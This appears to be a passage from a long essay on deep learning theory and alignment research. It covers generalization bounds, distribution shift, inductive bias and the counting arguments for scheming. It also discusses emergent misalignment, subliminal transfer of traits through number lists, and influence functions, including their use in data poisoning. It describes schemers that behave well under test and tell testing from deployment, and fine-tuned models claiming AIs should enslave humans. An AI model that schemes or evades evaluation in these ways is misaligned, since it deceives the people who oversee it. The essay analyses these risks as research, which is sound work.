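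In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, a network learns to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of slightly different size in 1,000 dimensions. The trained network does well on fresh points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got the moved points wrong, even though on their own they are as typical a sample as the originals. A uniform bound has to hold for typical samples and for every network in the set, so it has to allow for a network with almost no true error but nearly 100% error on a typical-looking sample. This makes the bound nearly vacuous, however well the network generalizes.

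They also found that several published bounds grew as the training set got larger, while the test error fell. Their argument doesn't rule out the language-model results, because it concerns particular learning problems and those results mostly cover models that researchers had compressed or barely changed. (Kolter is an author of Finzi and colleagues' paper.) But their argument does mean one can't assume that a network generalizes for the reason a bound relies on.

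The compression results leave a similar gap. Their guarantees are derived from how far a trained model compresses, so a developer can't use them before training to decide which model to train. Finzi and colleagues say that their argument doesn't explain why the complexity is low in the first place. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the same criticism of information-theoretic accounts in general, describing them as insightful but incomplete until someone works out how training produces the compression.

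### When the inputs change

Everything so far assumes that the new examples come from the training distribution. The best-known attempt to drop this assumption is by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T, and write e_S(h) and e_T(h) for a model's true error on each. Then for every model h in H,

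e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, e_S + e_T, that any single model in H achieves on the two distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most d more than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

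A developer can estimate e_S from labelled source examples and can try to estimate d from unlabelled target inputs, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. But λ depends on the right answers in the target. Suppose a developer trains a filter for abusive messages, then changes the rules to forbid a third of the messages they used to allow. The messages are the same as before, so d is zero, and e_S hasn't changed. Without new labels, the developer can't tell from the data that λ has jumped, so they can't calculate Ben-David and colleagues' bound, even though it still holds.

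The usual response is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the right answer for any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. If H is also rich enough to contain the right rule, λ is zero. These assumptions aren't enough in CoinRun, treated as the problem of predicting where the player should go on each level. "Get the coin" is right on both distributions, so λ is zero. But "get the coin" and "go right" never disagree on the training levels and nearly always disagree once the coin has moved, so d is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous again. Removing "get the coin" from H would make d smaller, but it would make λ large because H would no longer contain the right rule.

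This problem isn't limited to one formula, because even the new levels, if unlabelled, don't show whether the designers wanted the coin or the right-hand wall. That information has to come from labels or from a defensible assumption.

### Maddison's work on covariate shift

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) asked in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* what kind of assumption would be enough. A representation is the internal summary of an input that a network passes to its final, decision-making step. They looked for representations for which any decision rule that is optimal on the source is also optimal on the target.

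They found two conditions that together guarantee robustness to any shift that leaves the best predictor unchanged, including covariate shifts. The representation has to keep enough information for one decision rule to do as well as possible on both the source and target distributions. It also has to cover the same range of values in both, so that the decision rule never receives a value from the target that didn't occur in training. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet, because discarding information makes the source and target look more alike but may remove what the task needs.

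The second condition can't be checked from source data alone. In practice, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison therefore used pairs of inputs that look different but call for the same decision. A photograph and a sketch of a dog might both have the caption "a dog", so training a network to match pictures with captions favours representations that don't depend on style. They used this idea to explain part of the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and then improved CLIP's representations enough to set a record on DomainBed, a set of tests in which the style or source of the images changes.

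This theory is useful and explains precisely why moving the coin in 2% of the training levels worked so well. Those levels taught the agent that the coin's position could vary while the aim stayed the same. But the theory, like that fix, helps only if somebody already knows which differences don't matter.

The paper appeared about a year after Open Philanthropy's grant to Maddison, and its subject fits the funder's description of the grant, but the shared subject isn't evidence that the grant paid for it. McAllester's award could not have paid for his basic work on PAC-Bayes bounds, which he did more than twenty years earlier.

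### What a certificate could cover

Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the model that the judge monitors keeps the same parameters, system prompt, way of choosing words and mix of prompts between certification and deployment. The mix may include attacks, as long as the same attacks occur at the same rate in deployment. If any of this changes, the developer has to collect new examples and recalculate the certificate. Companies update their models often and attackers look for attacks that still work, so such a certificate might not stay valid for long.

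Within those limits the guarantee is strong, because the proof makes no assumption about how the model learned or what it is trying to do. In principle it would cover even a scheming model. If the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will meet in deployment, the model can't recognize the tests and save its bad behaviour for later. But a date, a news story or access to a real bank account might be enough for it to tell deployment from testing, and tests run before deployment will nearly always lack something of the kind. The labels also have to be right, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the people labelling the answers can't recognize.

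Rare disasters are a further problem. When a model makes no errors on n examples, a tighter version of the simplest bound limits the true error to at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For an 80-bit adaptation, certifying a failure rate below one in a billion would take about 58 billion labelled examples with no errors.

Restricted assumptions about the shift would buy something definite. Two of the simplest need only a line of proof:

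- If no input is more than B times as common in deployment as in testing, and the right answers haven't changed, the error rate grows by at most a factor of B. A judge that is wrong 0.1% of the time in testing would be wrong at most 1% of the time under any shift with B = 10.
- If at most a fraction α of deployed inputs are of a new kind, the error rate rises by at most α, however badly the model handles them.

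These guarantees would help someone running a spam filter or a medical classifier whose patients are getting older, but they fit alignment less well. An input that never occurred in testing makes B infinite, as happened in CoinRun when the coin moved. A rise of one percentage point is small on average, but if the model can do serious damage only on the new 1% of inputs, the second guarantee still holds even if it fails on all of them. The restrictions that Open Philanthropy hoped for in its 2025 call would have to describe how the situation changes in more detail than a single number can.

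### Predictions made in advance

Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to a new distribution, and theirs is one of the best formal results of 2025–2026 on this question. The extension requires labelled examples from the new distribution that were not used to choose the model. The length of the model's description then drops out of the formula, and 1,000 labelled examples would give a margin of about four percentage points. This is a sound way to measure performance after a shift, but it relies on sampling, as a poll does, so the developer has to know what the new situation is and have examples of it. The result does not cover environments that keep changing between training and deployment.

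Another approach AISI points to is to keep labelling the inputs that arrive in deployment and training on them, so that the gap between training and use stays small. Developers then don't have to predict the shift, but the guarantee holds only on average, and a single error could still do large-scale harm. AISI asks whether something similar could work on actions a model is considering, before it takes them. It also asks how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question about forgetting.

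The most encouraging prediction is about image generators and is not a bound. These systems learn to turn random noise into pictures. A generator that learned its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so the new pictures that generators make are a kind of generalization that needs explaining. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites a 2025 study by Kamb and Ganguli (Ganguli is also on Open Philanthropy's list of awards). They assumed that the network works on small patches of the image and treats every position alike. This let them calculate, without training a network, roughly which new picture a simple generator would make from given noise. The predicted picture is a patchwork of pieces from different training images.

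Here a theory predicted behaviour that the training data alone don't determine. The networks were small. The random noise also has the same distribution in training and in use, so this isn't yet a prediction under distribution shift. But the theory succeeded by starting from how the network's design biases what it learns, which none of the general bounds include. To predict that the CoinRun agent would run past the coin, a theorist would need the same kind of knowledge about which of two equally successful rules the agent would learn.

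## Whether inductive biases can tell us if a model will scheme

A schemer and a well-behaved model can fit the training data equally well, so only the learning method's inductive biases can make one more likely than the other. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every prediction about inputs outside that data depends on these biases.

If k inputs weren't in training and each has "yes" or "no" as its right answer, there are 2^k possible sets of right answers. Without further assumptions, all of them are consistent with the training data. Whatever a model answers on one of these inputs, it agrees with half of the sets. Every learning method therefore averages 50% across all the sets, even one that learns the obvious pattern and then answers the opposite on anything new. A method does better than that on a particular task only when its inductive biases suit the task.

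### One training example and three models

A model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the right answer 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Here are three such pairs, with their predictions for the new input (1, 0):

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (1, 0) | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
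|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) finds (1, 2). The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2). Every step is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits the example is (1, 2). Of all the weights that fit the example, (1, 2) also has the smallest sum of squares.

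Now write each weight as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², start every u and v at the same number α, and train those instead. This model can make exactly the same predictions as before. But the gradient for each u is proportional to u, so the numbers grow exponentially. If the steps are very small, the weights follow the curve

w₁ = 2α² sinh(s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(2s)

where s rises from 0 until the weights fit the example. The function sinh(s) is close to s when s is small and close to ½eˢ when s is large. With α = 10, training stops at about s = 0.005, where the curve is still nearly straight, and the weights are almost exactly (1, 2). With α = 0.01, s has to reach about 5. By then w₂ has left w₁ far behind, and the weights are about (0.016, 2.492). As α shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. It is a sparse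 solution, meaning that it leaves some weights unused.

Neither method finds (5, 0), though one that heavily penalized the second weight would. Two developers whose setups differed only in α would see the same perfect training score, but one model would predict 1 for the new input and the other almost 0. That input, (1, 0), corresponds to the CoinRun level where the coin has moved.

### What theorists have proved about bias

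Both results in the example are cases of general theorems. For any linear model trained with squared error, gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squares. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses the version with squares and shows that the solution moves from the smallest sum of squares to the smallest sum of absolute values as the starting numbers shrink. These two extremes are a simple form of the lazy and rich training that proponents of learning mechanics describe.

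*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) has the best-known result for classification. It considers a linear classifier that can separate two classes perfectly. The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, but their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. This happens very slowly, with the remaining difference from that direction shrinking roughly as 1/ln(t) after t steps.

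*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists similar results for other settings, including proofs that gradient descent leads some linear networks to low-rank solutions. In a low-rank solution, a large weight matrix combines only a few independent patterns.

These theorems are exact, and some are surprising because the training method finds a large margin without being designed to, but they are also narrow. According to *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), theorists mostly analyse bias case by case, and a theorem about one network gives little insight into other architectures. Many of the proofs also assume that training succeeds, for example that the loss goes to zero, but developers stop training language models well before that.

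### The dispute over where the bias comes from

The theorems describe biases of gradient descent. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, which later received one of Open Philanthropy's grants, argued that the optimizer matters less than most theorists think. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with a "guess-and-check" procedure that draws all of a network's weights at random and discards the network unless it classifies every training example correctly.

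The networks were versions of LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters. The researchers trained them on between 2 and 32 images from two classes, taken from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They had to keep the training sets tiny because a classifier guessing at random would match 16 two-way labels only once in about 65,000 attempts, and 32 labels once in about 4 billion. According to the group's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, such a network can fit all its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. The networks found by guess-and-check did far better than that, and their accuracy was similar to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

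Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis" to explain this. It says that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. Almost any method of finding a setting that fits the training data would then find one that also does well on new data, and most of the bias would come from the network's architecture.

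Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights and compared the two kinds of network only when their rescaled training losses were similar. They admitted in their slides that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better. For larger training sets, they used other gradient-free searches and again found similar accuracy, but they acknowledged that those experiments don't directly support the hypothesis.

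Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem, which was that Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network gets every training example right, and gradient descent nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent scored 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3%, while guess-and-check was unaffected, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change their classifications.

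Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess-and-check, and almost all of those networks improved. Widening the networks helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess-and-check. Adding layers hurt guess-and-check and either hurt gradient descent or made no difference to it, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. Their findings are only partly consistent with *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), which proves, for a simplified problem, that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

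### More data and a proof

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained some of the contradictions. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible networks and counts how often each combination comes up. It is more likely to move towards the rarer combinations, so it can estimate counts that differ by many orders of magnitude. The longest run took 645 hours.

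These are the results for the smallest of the three networks, where "random" means the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

| Data | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
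| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and the architecture's bias matters more as data grow. The accuracy gap shrinks in most of their comparisons, but partly because both methods are approaching 100%. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained ones with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. By that measure, the advantage of full gradient descent grew on MNIST, though on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in place of digits, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The largest training set is also tiny by modern standards, so it's hard to say what would happen with a language model.

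There is now also a proof, in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), that a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data can generalize. The proof assumes that the network has width W and depth D, and that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, would explain the data. The large network can contain the small one. Only the weights that feed the small network's units, about wWD of the W²D total, have to take roughly the right values, and the rest can be almost anything. If W is 1,000 and w is 10, that is about 1% of the weights. Networks that contain the simple explanation therefore fill far more of the space of possible weights than networks that memorize, and the chance of an error on a new input falls roughly in proportion to wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples. A version of the result holds even if some of the labels are corrupted.

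Nobody could run this method on a real network, and Madhow and Wang intended it to find out how much generalization does not depend on the optimizer. Their guarantee also covers only new inputs from the training distribution. "Get the coin" and "go right" are both simple explanations of the CoinRun training levels, so a network that contained either would satisfy the theorem.

The Maryland experiments were finished before Open Philanthropy made its grant for this subject in August 2023. Chiang and colleagues had presented them that May at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Goldstein's group was already working on the question in 2019, when Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used pictures of the loss to explain why bad solutions might be hard to find. Goldstein also shared a $7.5 million award for deep learning theory, according to the University of Maryland's *Goldstein Part of $7.5M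 MURI Award*. The Open Philanthropy grant may have paid for later work on generalization, but it can't have led to the volume hypothesis.

### The arguments that training will produce a schemer

The volume hypothesis is about which of many fitting networks training will find. So are most arguments about scheming, which people concerned with AI risk mostly developed without using these theorems. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known version, the counting argument, in 2023. In outline:

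1. Many different long-term goals would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour would help it to pursue those goals later.
2. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to behave equally well.
3. Among the models that do well in training, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Training is more likely to find a kind of model if there are more possible models of that kind.
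5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith didn't endorse this strict form of the argument, and he warned that you learn little from counting goals unless you know how networks weight them. He preferred a hazier version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in goal-directed models that understand their own situation and are trained with ordinary methods.

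The fourth premise is the one that requires a theory of inductive bias. Write N_s and N_a for the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that do equally well in training, and p_s and p_a for the average probability that training finds any particular one of them. Then

odds of a schemer = (N_s / N_a) × (p_s / p_a)

The counting argument is about the first ratio and assumes that the second is close to 1. In the two-weight example, there were infinitely many solutions, but gradient descent from zero found the same one every time, so counting the others wouldn't have helped predict it.

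Two further arguments concern the second ratio. According to the simplicity argument, training favours models with short descriptions. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, while a well-behaved model needs the goal its designers intended, which may take a lot of detail to specify. According to the speed argument, training favours models that compute their answers quickly. A schemer has to work out that it is in training, what its trainers want, and whether misbehaving would be worth it this time. A model with the intended goal could use that computation for the task.

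The number of possible schemers favours scheming, while their extra complexity counts against it, so the answer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that possible schemers outnumber non-schemers by a million to one, or about 2²⁰, and that each extra bit in a model's description halves the chance that training produces it. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 against scheming if a schemer needs 30 more bits than a non-schemer, but about 1,000 to 1 in favour if it needs only 10 more. A modern network's parameters take up billions of bits, and no one can currently estimate the difference between a schemer and a non-schemer to within 20 bits.

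Researchers disagree even about whether a schemer would be simpler than an aligned model. To behave well in training, a schemer needs a full description of what its trainers want somewhere in its knowledge of the world. An aligned model could have the same description, and would need only a pointer to it in place of the schemer's own goal. In that case, having a simple goal would save the schemer very little complexity.

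### Paths through training

All of this assumes that training selects among finished models. Training may instead be a sequence of steps in which the early ones limit the later ones. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, allowed for both possibilities in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He said that researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning well, so he assessed how likely deception was under two accounts of how they might work. In one, the order in which a model learns things has little effect on where training ends, and in the other it has a large effect.

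If the order in which a model learns things matters, training could plausibly lead to scheming or away from it. A model might pick up a long-term goal early on, perhaps a proxy that happened to score well, and later learn enough about its situation to realize that it should play along with its trainers. From then on its goal would produce good scores, so training would not push the model to change it. Wheaton argues for the opposite outcome in *Deceptive Alignment is 1 Likely by Default*, an essay on the funder's website, on the grounds that a model that follows human directions would probably understand what its trainers want before it develops long-term goals and awareness of being in training. By then, gradient descent would have pointed it at the intended goal. Wheaton puts the probability of deception below 1%.

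Nobody has much evidence about whether a large model acquires goals or self-knowledge first, and the theorems about gradient descent don't cover either one. So the gap between the 1% and 25% estimates isn't mainly a disagreement about evidence.

### The reply from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the fourth premise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argued that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. An image classifier with ten classes could label 10,000 test images in 10^10,000 ways, and a large enough network could combine any of these labelings with perfect training accuracy. Fewer than one in 10^190 of them gets even 20% of the images right. Someone who counted possibilities would be certain that the classifier will fail on new images, but real classifiers usually succeed.

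They also doubted that a network contains anything like a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill in many ways without changing anything else. If goals only summarize behaviour, we can't count possible goals separately from possible behaviours.

The comparison with overfitting shows that the strict counting argument fails. The simple fix for CoinRun is further evidence against it, because the agent mostly learned to get the coin even though countless mistaken goals still fitted the varied levels.

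The comparison can't show that scheming is unlikely. Hubinger replied that he had in mind weightings that favour simple or fast programs, under which one would expect ordinary generalization, and that he had never meant to count functions equally. On that reading, the comparison with overfitting doesn't refute his argument, but his argument then depends entirely on the weighting. The bias towards simplicity that keeps image classifiers from overfitting could also favour schemers, if their goals really are simpler. The argument from overfitting therefore shows that p_s / p_a may be very far from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1.

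### What a theorem would have to supply

If the volume hypothesis is right, the probability that training finds a kind of model is proportional to the volume of parameter space that kind fills. The missing ratio, p_s / p_a, is then a ratio of volumes and could be measured as one. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose started from a trained network and estimated how much of the surrounding space contains networks that behave similarly. They found that this region was smaller for networks that had overfitted and generalized badly, as the hypothesis predicts.

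In principle, someone could apply this method to two language models that behaved identically in training, one of which was a schemer. They would first need a schemer, and one that researchers built on purpose might not resemble one that arose on its own. Peleg and Hein's results are another obstacle. If properly initialized gradient descent reliably finds good solutions that fill only a small part of parameter space, the ratio of the two models' volumes isn't the ratio of their probabilities of arising in training. So the dispute about guess-and-check, though it concerns image classifiers with 16 training examples, affects whether this approach to scheming could work.

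The theorems about gradient descent describe which weights training tends to produce, in terms of norms, margins or rank. To use one to predict scheming, a theorist would have to show that a schemer's weights have, say, a larger norm than an honest model's, and no one has a way to translate goals into norms. The theorems also mostly concern linear models and squared or logistic losses, while the goals that worry people would come from reinforcement learning or from long stretches of reasoning after training. Open Philanthropy had good reason to ask for such a theory in its 2025 call, but nothing theorists have proved so far should change anyone's estimate of the probability of scheming by much.

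### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have made more progress on a related failure, which they can produce at will. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

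The behaviour depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model didn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code was the same.

This is the two-weight example with a language model. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the training data but lead to different behavior everywhere else. No theory predicted which one the model would learn. The researchers found the effect by accident, and when they described the experiment to experts beforehand in a survey, the experts didn't foresee the result.

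Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for the inductive bias behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice, which also made it broadly misaligned. They then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. Penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine did work, so a narrow solution exists that ordinary training doesn't find.

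The broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a change of the same size in the model, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted towards the broad solution. The broad change also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text, which suggests that it used a distinction that had already helped the model when it first learned from the internet.

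The comparison of size and loss uses the same idea as the smallest-norm theorems. If a training method favors small changes, it will favor the solution that lowers the loss most for a small change. In the two-weight example, a theorist can work out that solution in advance. For the language model, the researchers had to build both solutions and measure them, so this is an explanation after the fact, though an unusually concrete one. To turn it into a prediction, someone would need to know the two candidate solutions for a new dataset, measure them before ordinary fine-tuning, and correctly say which one the model would learn.

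The misaligned models also weren't scheming, since they expressed contempt for humans to anyone who asked, which a schemer would avoid. Researchers who want to know p_s / p_a could still borrow Soligo and colleagues' method by trying to build both kinds of model and measuring which is easier to produce through training. Others have used attribution to study which training examples contribute to emergent misalignment.

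Open Philanthropy's money reached this research through channels other than its grants for learning theory. It supported Jan Betley and Owain Evans, two of the researchers behind the original finding. Soligo and Turner did their work in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. None of the professors who received the university grants co-wrote either paper.

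### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reports, along with a theorem, that a language model can pass a trait to a copy of the original model through lists of numbers. The researchers told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment was passed on in the same way. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on what remained still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions.

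The theorem explains how this is possible. Call the first model the teacher and the second the student, and suppose that both start with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes a small training step, Δ, which changes its parameters to θ₀ + Δ. Its output on any input changes by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how much each output responds to each parameter. The student then takes a step of gradient descent to match the teacher's output on that input. With squared error, its step points in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher, take the inner product of the two steps:

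Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher on any input. If the teacher took a gradient descent step that lowered some loss, such as a loss for failing to love owls, then a small enough step by the student won't raise that loss and will usually lower it. The numbers can have this effect without containing a hidden message about owls, as long as they come from a network whose parameters have moved in that direction.

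The proof doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters, because the difference between the two models' outputs is then no longer JΔ. In the experiments, traits mostly failed to pass between models with different starting parameters. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same ones. A similar effect appeared in small image networks, where a student learned to recognize digits with more than 50% accuracy by imitating a teacher's outputs on random noise, even though those outputs weren't the ones used to classify digits.

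Cloud and Le did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, with colleagues from Truthful AI, Evans's nonprofit. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also an author. The theorem is about as close to ordinary learning theory as alignment research gets, and alignment researchers produced it without a learning theory grant.

Here too, the theorem seems to have come after the surprising result. But unlike the account of emergent misalignment, it predicts when the effect should and shouldn't appear, and the experiments largely match those predictions. That match wasn't guaranteed, because the theorem covers only one small step of fine-tuning and real fine-tuning takes many.

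The theorem also has limited relevance to scheming. Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), and they may filter out harmful content first. If the teacher were a schemer that behaved well when observed, its output would pass the filter, but a student with the same starting parameters could still move towards scheming. A developer could reduce that risk by using a student with different starting parameters. The theorem doesn't show how likely the teacher was to become a schemer.

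## How influence functions work and how accurate they are

Theorists usually can't predict what a model will learn from its data. But once a model is trained, developers can use influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to its behavior, without retraining it.

### The formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z of a model with parameters θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss

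R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and its solution θ(ε) depends on ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to ε. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. It records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

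dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). For the effect on an output f, such as the loss on a test image, the chain rule gives

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where moving them raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The last factor, ∇f, measures how much the output responds to that change.

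### Removing one number from three

The simplest possible model predicts the same number θ for every data point. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε = −1/3. The formula therefore predicts that the estimate will fall by 1, from 3 to 2, but it actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

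The formula predicts the right direction but a movement that is a third too small, because it uses the curvature of the original loss. Removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature, which leaves H at 2/3. Dividing the push of 1 by 2/3 gives the correct movement of 1.5.

If the data are n numbers with mean m, removing x changes the mean by −(x − m)/(n − 1), while the formula predicts −(x − m)/n. The prediction is (n − 1)/n times the actual change, which is 2/3 for three numbers and 0.999 for a thousand. The error shrinks with more data because the formula ignores the removed example's share of the curvature, and each example's share is smaller in a larger dataset.

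The error becomes large again when a developer removes a large group. If the group has k of the n numbers, the formula gives (n − k)/n of the true effect, so it underestimates the effect by 1% when the group is 1% of the data and by half when the group is half.

Predicting an output of the model, such as its loss, can add a further error. On a test value of 4, the loss is 0.5 before the removal, and the formula predicts that it will rise to 1.5. It actually rises to 3.125, partly because the estimate moves further than predicted and partly because the formula treats the loss curve as a straight line.

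### From statistics to neural networks

Statisticians developed these methods in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to find data points with a large effect on a linear model. Their datasets were small, and one study from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the method practical for much larger models. (Liang is the Open Philanthropy grantee at Stanford.)

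The main obstacle was computing H⁻¹. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, and inverting it directly would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoided writing H down. A computer can multiply H by a vector in roughly the time it takes to calculate a gradient, and by repeating this it can find a vector s that approximately solves Hs = ∇f. It has to do this once for each test input. The influence of any training example on that input is then −s · ∇L.

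Koh and Liang first tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets all the assumptions of the derivation. They trained it on 55,000 handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model misclassified. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining. They then tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, which hadn't converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

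In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence functions to explain a failure caused by skewed training data. They had hospital records for 20,000 diabetic patients, of whom 24 were children under 10, and three of these children had been readmitted after leaving hospital. They deleted 20 of the children who hadn't been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. A model trained on these records wrongly predicted readmission for many children in the test data. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. Influence functions identified the four remaining children, who were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

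This kind of use would help with a failure like CoinRun's. But the hospital model was a logistic regression, the type of model for which the formula is most reliable.

The formula can also help an attacker. Koh and Liang took a classifier that told dogs from fish and altered its training images invisibly, in the way that would most increase the loss on a particular test image. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten was enough for all but one of the 591. They trained only the last layer of this network, so the trained part was again a logistic regression.

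### What goes wrong in deep networks

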